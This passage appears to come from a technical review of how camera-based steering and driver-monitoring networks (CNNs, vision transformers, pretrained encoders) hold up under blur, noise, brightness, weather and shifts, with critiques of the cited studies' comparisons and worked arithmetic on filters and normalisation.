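| CNN | 100 | 40.9 | 40.7 | 39.2 | 40.4 |
| ViT | 100 | 63.3 | 56.3 | 49.4 | 57.2 |
| Recurrent CNN, 16 frames | 59.0 | 54.0 | 45.3 | 39.4 | 47.0 |
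| ViT, 16 frames | 61.0 | 60.5 | 46.3 | 36.9 | 49.2 |
| ViT head on DINO features | – | 86.2 | 81.9 | 85.3 | 84.0 |
| ViT head on CLIP features | – | 86.9 | 84.8 | 89.2 | 86.4 |
| ViT head on BLIP-2 features | 100 | 89.0 | 87.6 | 89.8 | 88.5 |

The paper defines two measures, the share of the 200 steps driven before a failure and the share of episodes without a failure. It is not clear which one these figures use. If they use the share of steps, the CNN drove for an average of 2.7 seconds before failing. A car that went straight ahead would also last a second or two, so the CNN may already be close to the lowest score the test can produce. That would explain why a second and third change barely lowered its score.

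### How much of the gap comes from the architecture

The ViT scored 16.8 points higher than the CNN, and the CNN scored 3.5 points higher than the fully connected network. With 1,500 test episodes per network, chance variation between episodes could account for about four points at most. It is harder to judge how much the scores would change if Mallak and Maalouf retrained the networks from different starting weights. They mention averaging over multiple seeds but don't say how many, and a full training run took about four days.

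They describe the ViT and the CNN as the same size but don't give the number of weights in either. The ViT takes 16.8 milliseconds per image, about 2.4 times as long as the CNN. This difference doesn't prove that the ViT is larger, but it doesn't support a close match in size either.

*See Less, Drive Better* (Mallak, Aasi and colleagues, 2026), published a month earlier by the same group, casts more doubt on the gap. It used the same simulator and training condition and almost the same tests, but its CNN averaged 55 per cent in unfamiliar conditions, 15 points more than the later CNN and nearly as much as the later ViT. The paper also reports that transformer versions performed similarly to its CNN. Its episodes lasted about 20 seconds, which should have made a high score harder to reach. Two CNNs from one group can evidently differ by almost as much as the reported gap between a CNN and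 a ViT.

In *Are All Vision Models Created Equal?*, Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2022) ran a broader comparison in VISTA with 21 networks. Nine were convolutional and twelve were patch-based, which means they cut the picture into patches as a ViT does. The team trained the networks on summer and winter drives, tuned the learning rate for each one, and randomly varied the brightness, contrast and saturation of the training pictures. Each network drove 200 times in each of five conditions. None crashed in summer or winter. The table gives the average share of runs that ended in a crash in the other three conditions, calculated from each network's crash counts.

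| Networks | Fall | Spring | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 convolutional | 15% | 22% | 49% |
| 12 patch-based | 10% | 30% | 45% |
| *of these, 6 "small" versions* | 11% | 29% | 32% |
| *of these, 6 "tiny" versions* | 10% | 30% | 58% |

Over all 1,000 runs, the convolutional networks crashed 172 times on average and the patch-based ones 169 times. Network size made a much larger difference, almost entirely at night. The small ViT crashed 131 times, the team's plain CNN 145 times and the tiny ViT 207 times. Whether a ViT beats a CNN in this test depends on the ViT's size, so the network sizes missing from Mallak and Maalouf's study matter a good deal. In a later version of the work, *Overparametrization helps offline-to-online generalization of closed-loop control from pixels* (2024), Lechner and colleagues conclude that scale does most to improve driving in unfamiliar conditions, whatever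 the architecture.

Among the 21 networks, the convolutional ones tolerated a wider range of training settings than the patch-based ones. This favours Mallak and Maalouf's result, because they used the same learning rate for every network, which is more likely to have held back their ViT than their CNN. Their training data were also narrower. A ViT may have an advantage when it has been trained on only one season and one kind of road, and lose most of it when the training pictures are more varied.

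Baresi, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models*, found that the models' ranking can also depend on how a tester produces the scene change. They drove DAVE-2, Chauffeur, Epoch and a ViT in the Udacity simulator while image generators changed the scenery in nine ways, for example to desert, forest or night. One method edited the whole image from a text instruction. Another repainted the surroundings and was designed to leave the road unchanged. A third did the same, then refined the whole image to make it more realistic. The table shows the combined number of collisions and lane departures.

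| Method | DAVE-2 | Chauffeur | Epoch | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole picture edited | 107 | 104 | 151 | 49 |
| Surroundings repainted | 12 | 11 | 41 | 33 |
| Surroundings repainted, picture refined | 4 | 14 | 28 | 46 |
| *Total* | 123 | 129 | 220 | 128 |

The ViT failed less than half as often as any other model when the whole picture changed, but more often than the others on the refined pictures. Its total number of failures was nearly the same as for DAVE-2 and Chauffeur. In unfamiliar scenery, its steering became up to 3.4 times as jerky, while the three CNNs mostly steered more smoothly than usual.

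### What pretrained features add

Mallak and Maalouf's highest scores come from networks that combine a large, frozen image encoder with a compact ViT, called the head. The encoder, pretrained on images from the internet, turns each patch of the camera picture into a list of numbers. Only the head is trained on the driving data, to turn those numbers into driving commands. Of the pretrained models, DINO was trained on images alone and CLIP on images with matching text, while BLIP-2 connects an image encoder to a language model.

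With a ViT as the driving network, replacing raw pixels with features from frozen pretrained encoders raised the success rate from 57.2 per cent to between 84.0 and 88.5. That gain of 27 to 31 points is much larger than the 17-point difference between the CNN and the ViT. Some of it may come from the encoders' size rather than their pretraining, because they are large transformers that add many layers to the network. To isolate the effect of pretraining, a tester would have to train the same encoder from scratch on the driving data. Attaching a convolutional head to the frozen features would show whether a CNN benefits as much.

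Pretrained features don't guarantee robustness either. In the earlier study, Mallak and colleagues tested a method that divides the picture into regions and gives every pixel in a region the same pretrained features. It averaged 47 per cent in unfamiliar conditions, less than the CNN without pretraining, and reached only 72 per cent in the training condition. The team suspects that the software that divides the picture missed parts of the scene.

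When the same team removed a random half of BLIP-2's patch features from every frame, average success rose from 84.2 to 90.4 per cent. The remaining half still describes the scene because attention has already mixed information from the whole picture into each patch. The team argues that removing features at random stops the driving network from relying on accidental patterns in the duplicated information.

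The drawback is slower processing. Each picture takes about 40 milliseconds with DINO's features, about 67 milliseconds with CLIP's and 2.4 seconds with BLIP-2, while a camera running at 30 frames per second delivers a picture every 33 milliseconds. In 2.4 seconds, the simulated car of Ghalan and colleagues would travel 21 metres.

### Which change does most harm to which network

Mallak and Maalouf found that, averaged over their networks, moving from rural to urban roads lowered success by about 31 per cent, as did moving from day to night. Replacing cars with animals lowered it by about 10 per cent, and moderate rain by about 7 per cent.

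Networks differ widely despite the tie between urban roads and night driving. With BLIP-2 features, success fell from 100 to 60.6 per cent on urban roads but only to 92.1 per cent at night. The paper's text gives no such breakdown for the fully connected network, the CNN or the plain ViT. The earlier study gives one for its CNN, shown here in per cent beside two ViT policies with pretrained features.

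| Condition | CNN | Image-only features | BLIP-2 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rural, fall | 90 | 95 | 91 |
| Rural, spring | 84 | 86 | 96 |
| Rural, night | 30 | 80 | 89 |
| Rural, winter with snow | 14 | 88 | 96 |
| Urban, dry day | 55 | 77 | 62 |
| Urban, rain | 69 | 81 | 81 |
| Urban, night | 45 | 81 | 78 |

Snow reduced the CNN's performance most, followed by darkness, while both policies with pretrained features lost most on dry urban roads. BLIP-2's features almost eliminated the losses from snow and darkness but added only 7 points in town by day. Networks trained on the same drives can therefore differ in which conditions reduce their performance most.

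The CNN did better in town in the rain than on a dry day, but the rain probably wasn't the cause. VISTA replays recordings, so a change of weather also means a different recorded drive, which may have easier streets or lighter traffic. The later BLIP-2 policy improved from 60.6 per cent in town by day to 84.8 per cent at night. Mallak and Maalouf suggest that this is because street lighting restores visible edges, but a different route could also explain the improvement.

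Their figure of 7 per cent for rain most likely comes from a single BLIP-2 policy, which scored 93.1 per cent in urban rain after training that included dry urban days. The networks trained only on rural summer days were tested in rain only in town, so rain was never the only change for them. The figure therefore can't be used to judge how a CNN or a ViT without pretraining copes with rain.

The largest drop, 84.6 per cent from fall to spring, needs similar caution. It can only be measured on networks trained in fall, and the paper describes just one, which was trained on a single drive. The drop from summer to spring was 15 per cent.

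### Sixteen frames instead of one

Mallak and Maalouf tested whether earlier frames help a network cope when the current one is poor, using clips of 16 frames covering about one second. The recurrent CNN, which carries information from frame to frame, reached 47.0 per cent, compared with 40.4 per cent for the single-frame CNN. The ViT fell from 57.2 per cent with one frame to 49.2 per cent with sixteen.

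Both multi-frame networks also drove badly in the training condition, scoring only 59 and 61 per cent, while the single-frame CNN and ViT scored 100. Mallak and Maalouf describe the multi-frame networks as more resilient to a first change, because the multi-frame ViT's score barely moved, from 61.0 to 60.5. But a network that already fails so often in the training condition has less room to get worse. The recurrent CNN's lead over the ordinary CNN also shrinks as changes are added, from 13 points with one change to 5 with two and almost nothing with three.

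These results count against the idea that memory makes a steering network robust in general. They don't test Tian and colleagues' narrower explanation for the steady activity in Chauffeur's LSTM, because night or snow affects all sixteen frames and leaves the network no good ones to use. A fairer test would blur or darken one frame in a clip, then five, then all of them, using a multi-frame network that drives properly on unaltered roads.

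### More drives or a different season

With summer drives only, training a ViT on 14 drives instead of 5 raised its average from 52.4 to 57.2 per cent, a gain of 4.8 points. The abstract attributes a gain of 11.8 points to the additional drives, but it compares the ViT trained on 14 summer drives with one trained on 5 spring drives, which averaged 45.4 per cent. The difference in season accounts for the other 7 points. Even the ViT trained on 5 summer drives was 12 points ahead of the CNN trained on 14 drives.

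The advice to train on winter and snow for the best protection against single changes is weaker still. A ViT trained that way scored 97.95 per cent with one change, far above the 65.5 per cent for summer training. But the winter score comes from only one test condition, which replaces cars with animals, one of the mildest changes in the study. The summer score covers five single changes, including night and town. Averaged over all unfamiliar conditions, winter training scored 50.9 per cent, slightly less than summer training.

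### The missing test with single transformations

No steering study seems to have tested whether a ViT and a CNN respond differently to blur or rotation by training both on the same drives, matching their sizes and applying one transformation at a time. The closest experiments come from other tasks.

Lechner and colleagues trained the same 21 architectures to play Atari games and then blurred, brightened or darkened the screen, added noise or cut out a square. The patch-based networks did slightly better overall, but the small ViT beat the plain CNN in only two of the four games. The published scores average all ten alterations, so they don't show whether blur and brightness affected the two types differently.

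*Improved Robustness of Vision Transformer via PreLayerNorm in Patch Embedding* (2021) trains four CNNs and two transformers in the same way to recognise types of car and breeds of dog, then measures their accuracy separately under translation, rotation, brightness and contrast changes at several severities. The same procedure would work for steering if the tester also corrected the reference steering angle for translated and rotated images. The networks would also need to be closer in size, because ViT-L, the larger transformer, has about twelve times as many weights as ResNet-50, one of the CNNs.

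## Why models differ: input format, layers and training data

Two networks can react in opposite ways to the same altered camera frame. The cause may be a difference in their input format, layers or training images. Some of these effects follow from arithmetic alone. Experiments have tested others, though mostly on networks that recognise objects rather than steer, and a few are still conjecture.

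### Subtracting consecutive frames

Rambo receives the differences between consecutive frames instead of the frames themselves. Suppose a pixel has the value I₁ in one frame and I₂ in the next. Adding β to both frames, or multiplying both by α, gives:

(I₂ + β) − (I₁ + β) = I₂ − I₁

αI₂ − αI₁ = α(I₂ − I₁)

An equal change in brightness therefore cancels exactly, while a contrast factor of 1.2 makes every difference 20 per cent larger. The cancellation fails when values would exceed the maximum of 255 and are capped there. For example, a pixel that goes from 180 to 220 has a difference of 40. Adding 50 gives 230 and 255, which reduces the difference to 25. Adding 100 makes both values 255, which reduces it to zero.

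It also fails when only one frame changes. If a pixel should be 100 in all three frames but the middle frame is 20 units too bright, the two differences are +20 and −20 instead of zero. On Rambo's rescaled range, where 127 means no change, the pixel is about 137 in one difference image and 117 in the other. A network with this input can therefore ignore a slow change in brightness from morning to noon and still react to a flicker.

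DeepTest nevertheless recorded a response to brightness in all three of Rambo's networks. ARiSE-Lab's code adds the brightness after the subtraction, to one of the two difference images, so this result doesn't contradict the arithmetic. Rescaling halves every difference, so adding β there has the same effect as if the scene suddenly brightened by 2β between two frames. DeepTest's settings of 10 to 100 therefore correspond to sudden increases of 20 to 200 units. The cancellation follows from the formula, but the main experiment didn't test it.

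The guided search comes closer, because its script for Rambo alters the camera frames before the subtraction, but it gives the three frames slightly different settings. The brightness setting rises by 1 per frame, so the subtraction removes almost all of the change. The contrast factor rises by 0.1 per frame, which makes a motionless pixel with a value of 150 appear to brighten by 15 units each time. The shear factor also changes by 0.1, which moves a point in row 400 sideways by 40 pixels per frame. A single-frame model never receives this false motion, but it makes up nearly all of Rambo's input. This false motion may partly explain why the guided search found so many more errors in Rambo than in the other two models.

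### One altered frame in a window of 100

Chauffeur's LSTM reads the CNN's output for 100 frames, so one altered frame may have little influence on the steering. A simple running memory shows how little:

mₜ = k × mₜ₋₁ + (1 − k) × xₜ

Here x is a feature of the newest frame, m is the memory and k is the share of the old memory that the network keeps. If an alteration changes the newest frame's feature by 10, the memory changes by 5 when k is 0.5, by 1 when k is 0.9 and by 0.1 when k is 0.99. A plain average of 100 frames would also change by 0.1. If the alteration affects all 100 frames, the memory changes by almost 10 when k is 0.5 or 0.9, and by 6.3 when k is 0.99.

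An LSTM has no fixed k. At every step, its gates set how much of the old memory each unit keeps, and a network that has learned to steer by the latest frame would keep little of it. A long window therefore makes dilution possible but does not guarantee it.

Whether dilution explains the LSTM's steady activity in DeepTest depends on how many of the 100 frames the test altered, which Tian and colleagues don't report. In ARiSE-Lab's script for measuring Chauffeur's accuracy, the first picture fills all 100 places in the window, and each later picture replaces the oldest. If the neuron test worked the same way, the window would contain no unaltered frames to dilute the change if the first picture was altered, or after 100 altered pictures in a row.

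Tian and colleagues leave the matter to future work, so their explanation is still a conjecture. The LSTM has few inactive units, which explains the result at least as well.

### Edge filters, biases and normalisation

The edge filter (−1, 0, 1) subtracts a pixel's left-hand neighbour from its right-hand one. At the second pixel of the row 100, 100, 180, 180, it gives 180 − 100 = 80. The table shows this response after three changes, first on the raw values and then on values normalised for each picture. Normalising subtracts the row's own average and divides by its standard deviation.

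| Row | Values | Response, raw | Response, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100, 100, 180, 180 | 80 | 2.00 |
| Brightness + 50 | 150, 150, 230, 230 | 80 | 2.00 |
| Contrast × 1.2 | 120, 120, 216, 216 | 96 | 2.00 |
| Three-pixel average | 100, 127, 153, 180 | 53 | 1.79 |

The blur removes a third of the raw response. On the same row, a filter that compares adjacent pixels loses two-thirds of its response, which falls from 80 to 27, while one that compares the first pixel with the fourth loses nothing. Two CNNs with different filters can therefore differ in their sensitivity to blur from the first layer onwards.

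The brightness change cancels only because the filter's weights add up to zero, which the design of a CNN does not require. In general, adding β to every pixel changes the response by β times the sum of the weights. The response of the filter (−1, 0, 1.5), whose weights add up to 0.5, would rise from 170 to 195 when the row brightens by 50.

Each unit then adds a constant, the bias, and ReLU turns a negative result into zero. With a bias of −90, the unit in the table is inactive on the original row, because 80 − 90 is negative, but outputs 6 after the contrast change. With a bias of −60, it is active on the original row and inactive after the blur. Networks with identical filters but different biases can therefore differ in whether a transformation activates a unit.

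Contrast also affects deeper layers. Multiplying the picture by α multiplies the filter's response by α but leaves the bias unchanged. In a ReLU network without biases or other constants, every layer's output would be multiplied by α, so a contrast factor of 1.2 would change a steering command from 5 degrees to 6. Biases break this scaling in a way that depends on the trained weights.

Normalising each picture by its own average and spread removes uniform changes in brightness and contrast before the first filter, as the last column of the table shows. It also makes up for part of the blur, because blurring reduces the spread by which the values are divided. DAVE-2 instead rescales its input by a fixed rule, which doesn't remove brightness or contrast changes. If the rule divides by 127.5 and subtracts 1, for example, a brightness increase of 50 reaches the first filter as an increase of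 0.39.

Chauffeur's histogram equalisation goes further, since its result depends on the order of the pixel values and how many pixels have each value. The row 100, 100, 180, 180 becomes 0, 0, 255, 255 with or without added brightness or contrast. Even so, DeepTest's contrast settings activated many new neurons in Chauffeur's CNN. One plausible cause is that strong contrast pushes different values to the same maximum, which destroys their order. Another is that the equalisation treats only the brightness plane, so the two colour planes still change.

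Networks also differ in their normalisation layers. Batch normalisation, common in CNNs, normally uses averages stored during training when the network is in use, so it doesn't adapt to one unusually bright picture. Layer normalisation, common in transformers, calculates its averages from the current input. A standard ViT applies it after the patches have passed through the first set of weights. The 2021 PreLayerNorm study moved it into the step that turns patches into lists of numbers, and the modified transformer performed better under contrast changes.

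These effects all follow from the operations themselves, but it is still a conjecture that they explain the differences between the steering models tested so far. A direct test would be to train two copies of DAVE-2 on the same drives, one with the fixed rule and one with per-image normalisation, and then brighten the same frames for both.

### Shifts and rotations

When a picture shifts, the output of a convolutional filter shifts with it. For example, subtracting each pixel from its right-hand neighbour in the row 100, 100, 100, 180, 180, 180 gives 0, 0, 80, 0, 0. If the edge moves one pixel to the right, the 80 also moves one place to the right, giving 0, 0, 0, 80, 0.

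A stride of 2 breaks this property because the layer keeps only every other result. Keeping the first, third and fifth values gives 0, 80, 0 for the original row and 0, 0, 0 for the shifted one, so a one-pixel shift removes the edge from this filter's output.

Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, found that a small shift or rescaling of a picture can drastically change a CNN image classifier's answer. They attribute this instability to CNNs discarding positions without first removing patterns too fine for the remaining positions to represent. According to the sampling theorem, regularly spaced samples can represent a pattern faithfully only if it repeats less often than once every two samples.

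The usual remedy in signal processing is to smooth before sampling. Suppose the layer first replaces each result with a weighted average that gives half the weight to the value itself and a quarter to each neighbour. The original row becomes 0, 20, 40, 20, 0, and keeping every other value leaves 0, 40, 0. The shifted row leaves 0, 20, 20. The two sets still differ, but both retain the edge and add up to 40.

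In *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (2019), Richard Zhang added this smoothing to several well-known CNNs. The networks' classifications became more consistent when images were shifted, and their accuracy on ordinary images also rose. This tests the explanation directly because the smoothing targets the step thought to cause the problem, although the networks were performing object recognition rather than steering.

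DAVE-2 has three layers with a stride of 2, so only shifts by a multiple of 8 pixels move the last convolutional layer's output by a whole number of positions. Even then, new content at the picture's borders can change some values. A vision transformer with patches of 16 pixels has the same limitation on a larger scale. A shift of 16 pixels moves each patch's content into the next patch, where it gets a different position code, while a shift of 5 pixels changes the content of every patch that isn't uniform. Neither design guarantees the same output after a shift, and *Lost in Translation* (2024) reports that small realistic transformations still cause problems for modern networks.

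The fully connected layers of a steering network are designed to make its output depend on where features appear in the image. DAVE-2's last convolutional layer has 18 positions across the width of the image, and each unit in the next layer has a separate weight for every filter at every position. Suppose a lane marking produces a value of 10, and a unit's weights are 0.02 at the fifth position and 0.05 at the sixth. When the marking moves from the fifth position to the sixth, its contribution to the unit rises from 0.2 to 0.5. If the weights were the same at every position, the network could not steer by the marking's position.

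This limits how far results from classifier studies apply to steering. A picture of a cat still shows a cat when the cat moves 10 pixels to the left, so any change in a classifier's answer is an error, whereas a steering command may have to change. A jagged response would be a fault in a steering network, where a shift of 3 pixels changes the command more than a shift of 6 pixels does, or in the opposite direction. PilotNet's response to shifts was smooth in the test by Bojarski and colleagues, but that result was a median over 200 pictures, which can hide jumps on individual pictures.

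Shifting an image shifts the output of a convolution, but rotating the image doesn't simply rotate the output, because the filter keeps its orientation. In a block of 3×3 pixels whose columns have the values 100, 100 and 180, the horizontal filter (−1, 0, 1) gives 80 at the centre. After a quarter turn, the rows have these values instead, so the pixels within each row are equal and the filter gives zero. A CNN needs a different filter to detect the same edge at the new angle.

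This effect is slight for small angles. On a smooth edge, the response of a horizontal difference filter falls in proportion to the cosine of the angle, so it loses 0.1 per cent at 3 degrees and 13 per cent at 30 degrees. The response of a filter that compares pixels vertically grows in proportion to the sine, reaching 5 per cent of the full response at 3 degrees and 50 per cent at 30 degrees. A strong rotation can therefore activate units that were silent before, whereas a mild one acts mainly by moving pixels.

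In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (2019), Logan Engstrom and colleagues found that ordinary rotations and shifts, without any specially calculated noise, were enough to make image classifiers fail. Adding randomly rotated and shifted copies to the training set gave only limited protection against the worst combinations of rotation and shift. *Convolutional Neural Networks Are Not Invariant to Translation* (2021) argues that CNNs can nevertheless learn to be invariant to shifts. In Azulay and Weiss's experiments, however, data augmentation made CNNs stable only for images very similar to typical training images.

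### Fine and coarse detail

Any picture can be described as a sum of striped patterns, from broad bands to stripes only two pixels wide. A pattern's spatial frequency is its number of stripes per unit of length, so fine detail has a high frequency and a gradual change from light to dark has a low one. A transformation can be described by its effect on each frequency.

A three-pixel average multiplies the strength of a pattern that repeats every p pixels by (1 + 2 cos(360°/p))/3:

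| Pattern repeats every | Share of its strength left after the blur |
|---|---|
| 3 pixels | 0% |
| 4 pixels | 33% |
| 8 pixels | 80% |
| 16 pixels | 95% |
| 32 pixels | 99% |

If no pixel values are clipped, changing brightness by adding a constant alters only the image's average, which is its zero-frequency component, and changing contrast by multiplying by a constant scales all frequencies equally. Random noise adds about the same amount at every frequency. Since most of the variation in ordinary photographs is at low frequencies, noise obscures fine detail first. Fog mostly affects broad areas.

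A network's input size limits how much fine detail it receives. Epoch shrinks each frame from 640 to 128 pixels wide, so it cannot represent patterns that repeat more often than once every 10 camera pixels. A three-pixel blur of the camera frame leaves 87 per cent of the contrast of a 10-pixel pattern, so it removes little of the detail that would survive Epoch's resizing. A network that receives the frame at full width can lose much more detail to the same blur. Two models with identical layers could therefore differ in their sensitivity to blur simply because they resize the frame differently.

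In 2019, Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich introduced ImageNet-C, a standard way to measure such weaknesses and the source of Shen and colleagues' additional effects. It applies 15 types of corruption, each at five severities, to the test pictures of ImageNet, a large object-recognition dataset. The corruptions cover noise, blur, weather and digital effects such as contrast changes and compression, but none rotates or shifts the whole picture.

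ImageNet-C also offers one way to compare different transformations, which lack a common unit. For each type of corruption, the score is the network's total error over the five severities, divided by the same total for AlexNet, a CNN from 2012. If a network's average error is 40 per cent on blurred pictures and AlexNet's is 80, the score for blur is 0.5. If the figures for brightness are 30 and 50 per cent, the score is 0.6. The network makes fewer errors on brightened pictures than on blurred ones, but does worse on them relative to AlexNet. The scale depends on AlexNet's weaknesses, much as the scale used by Shen and colleagues depends on Inception-v3.

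Hendrycks and Dietterich found that newer CNNs made fewer errors on corrupted pictures mainly because they were more accurate in general. The accuracy lost to corruption hardly changed from AlexNet to the much deeper ResNet. This is evidence that more or better layers don't make a network robust by themselves.

In the same year, Dong Yin and colleagues' *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* compared ordinary classifiers with classifiers that had the same layers but were trained on noisy or adversarial pictures. Both kinds of training made the networks more robust to corruptions concentrated at high frequencies, such as noise, but less robust to those concentrated at low frequencies, such as fog and contrast changes.

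### How augmentation shapes the filters

A simplified model shows why such a trade can arise. Suppose a network is a single filter with weights w, trained to minimise the mean squared error. Random brightness changes with an average of zero and a variance of σ² then add one term to the error, and independent noise of the same variance in every pixel adds another:

added by brightness changes: σ² × (Σw)²

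added by noise: σ² × Σw²

Training with brightness changes penalises the filters that react to brightness, which are those whose weights don't add up to zero. Training with noise instead penalises large weights, whatever their sum.

A narrow filter, (−1, 1), and a wide one, (−½, −½, ½, ½), both give 80 at the central edge of the row 100, 100, 180, 180. Both filters' weights add up to zero, so brightness training does not favour either. The squared weights add up to 2 for the narrow filter and 1 for the wide one, so noise training favours the wide filter. The three-pixel blur also weakens the wide filter's output less, reducing it to 53, compared with 27 for the narrow filter.

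The wide filter halves the penalty from noise, but its disadvantage is that it responds twice as strongly to a gradual change in brightness, such as the edge of a fog bank or a soft shadow. If the values rise by 3 units per pixel, the narrow filter gives 3 and the wide one gives 6. Real networks have many layers and can combine filters, so this example doesn't prove that they behave the same way, but it reproduces the pattern that Yin and colleagues measured.

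The effect of rotation and translation augmentation on a steering network depends on the labels. Training on shifted images weakens the network's response to shifts if the images keep the driver's original steering command, and strengthens it if the command is corrected for the shift, as in NVIDIA's training data. Translation augmentation could therefore make one model less sensitive to shifts and another more sensitive.

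More recent work with classifiers confirms that training pictures matter. Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025), in *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, note that adding noise during training helps especially with high-frequency corruptions, and that adding it only in patches avoids a loss of accuracy on clean pictures. Their method mixes real pictures with computer-generated ones and repaints some of them in the style of paintings. Repainting replaces textures but keeps shapes, which should push a network to recognise objects by their outlines. The method reached 93.5 per cent accuracy on the corrupted versions of CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, and 50.9 per cent on those of the harder TinyImageNet.

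A steering network might likewise rely on asphalt texture or on the lane's outline, which blur would affect differently. None of the steering experiments measured this, so for steering it is only a hypothesis.

The repainted pictures also cast doubt on FID as a guide to training. On CIFAR-100, a version with 100 classes, the generated pictures had an FID of 3.3 from the real ones without repainting and 41.1 when Siedel and colleagues repainted all of them. Accuracy and robustness were highest when they repainted 40 to 50 per cent, at an FID of about 10 to 13, so a greater distance by this measure helped up to a point. This is consistent with Villarreal and colleagues' earlier finding that, in steering, random strengths worked about as well as levels chosen by FID.

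Chou and colleagues found in their study of network geometry that the learning rate can affect how well a classifier performs on new classes. They also examined 20 published architectures, each available with two sets of weights. The newer weights were always more accurate on ImageNet, but for some architectures the older weights did better on new classes, so the architecture alone doesn't determine how a network behaves.

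The best evidence that training plays a role in steering networks is still the difference between the two copies of DAVE-2 in the simulator benchmark by Lambertenghi and colleagues, although the simulators also differed.

### Six networks with the same training pictures

In the driver-monitoring study *Beyond aggregate scores*, Florez-Zela (2026) reversed this arrangement by training six compact networks with different architectures on the same near-infrared pictures. The networks learned to tell whether a driver's eye is open or closed. All six started with weights pretrained on ImageNet and used the same training settings. The training pictures included random changes in brightness and contrast and rotations of up to 10 degrees, but no added noise or blur.

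The test set had 9,377 pictures, of which 8,028 showed closed eyes. Florez-Zela scored the networks by macro-F1, which averages a score for each class that reflects both false alarms and missed cases. A network that labelled every picture "closed" would be right in 86 per cent of cases but have a macro-F1 of only 0.46.

| Test pictures | Macro-F1 of the six networks |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.957 to 0.979 |
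| Strongest brightness change | 0.928 to 0.983 |
| Strongest motion blur | 0.868 to 0.931 |

Noise did far more damage and changed the ranking completely. MobileNetV3-Large, a CNN designed for phones, had the best score on unaltered pictures, 0.979. With the mildest noise, a standard deviation of 10 units, it classified every open eye as closed, and its score fell to 0.461. ShuffleNetV2, another compact CNN, failed in the same way. DeiT-Tiny, a small vision transformer, went from 0.975 to 0.969 with the mildest noise and 0.809 with the strongest. Blur and brightness changes also altered the order of the six networks, though the gaps were much smaller.

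The favourable result for transformers did not extend to EfficientFormer-L1, which also uses a transformer-style design but came close to classifying every eye as open under moderate noise. Florez-Zela concludes that his results don't support a general advantage for transformers, and that robustness depends on the complete architecture and the type of alteration. Steering tests that compared CNNs with ViTs also gave mixed results.

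The training pictures explain part of the pattern. Training included brightness changes, which did the least harm, but not noise, which did the most. However, it did not include blur either, and blur did much less harm than noise. DeiT-Tiny and MobileNetV3-Large were trained on the same driver-monitoring pictures, so those pictures cannot explain why DeiT-Tiny coped with noise while MobileNetV3-Large failed. That difference may come from the layers or from the ImageNet weights each network started with, which may have been trained with different augmentation. It may also be due to chance, because each network was trained only once on these pictures and the test set came from five people.

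Input format mattered again in a second test in the study. Florez-Zela had trained the networks on near-infrared pictures, which contained no colour, and tested them on colour pictures from a different dataset, then on grey versions of the same pictures. With the change to grey, MobileNetV3-Large's macro-F1 rose from 0.547 to 0.776, while DeiT-Tiny's rose only from 0.744 to 0.759, so the CNN replaced the transformer in first place.
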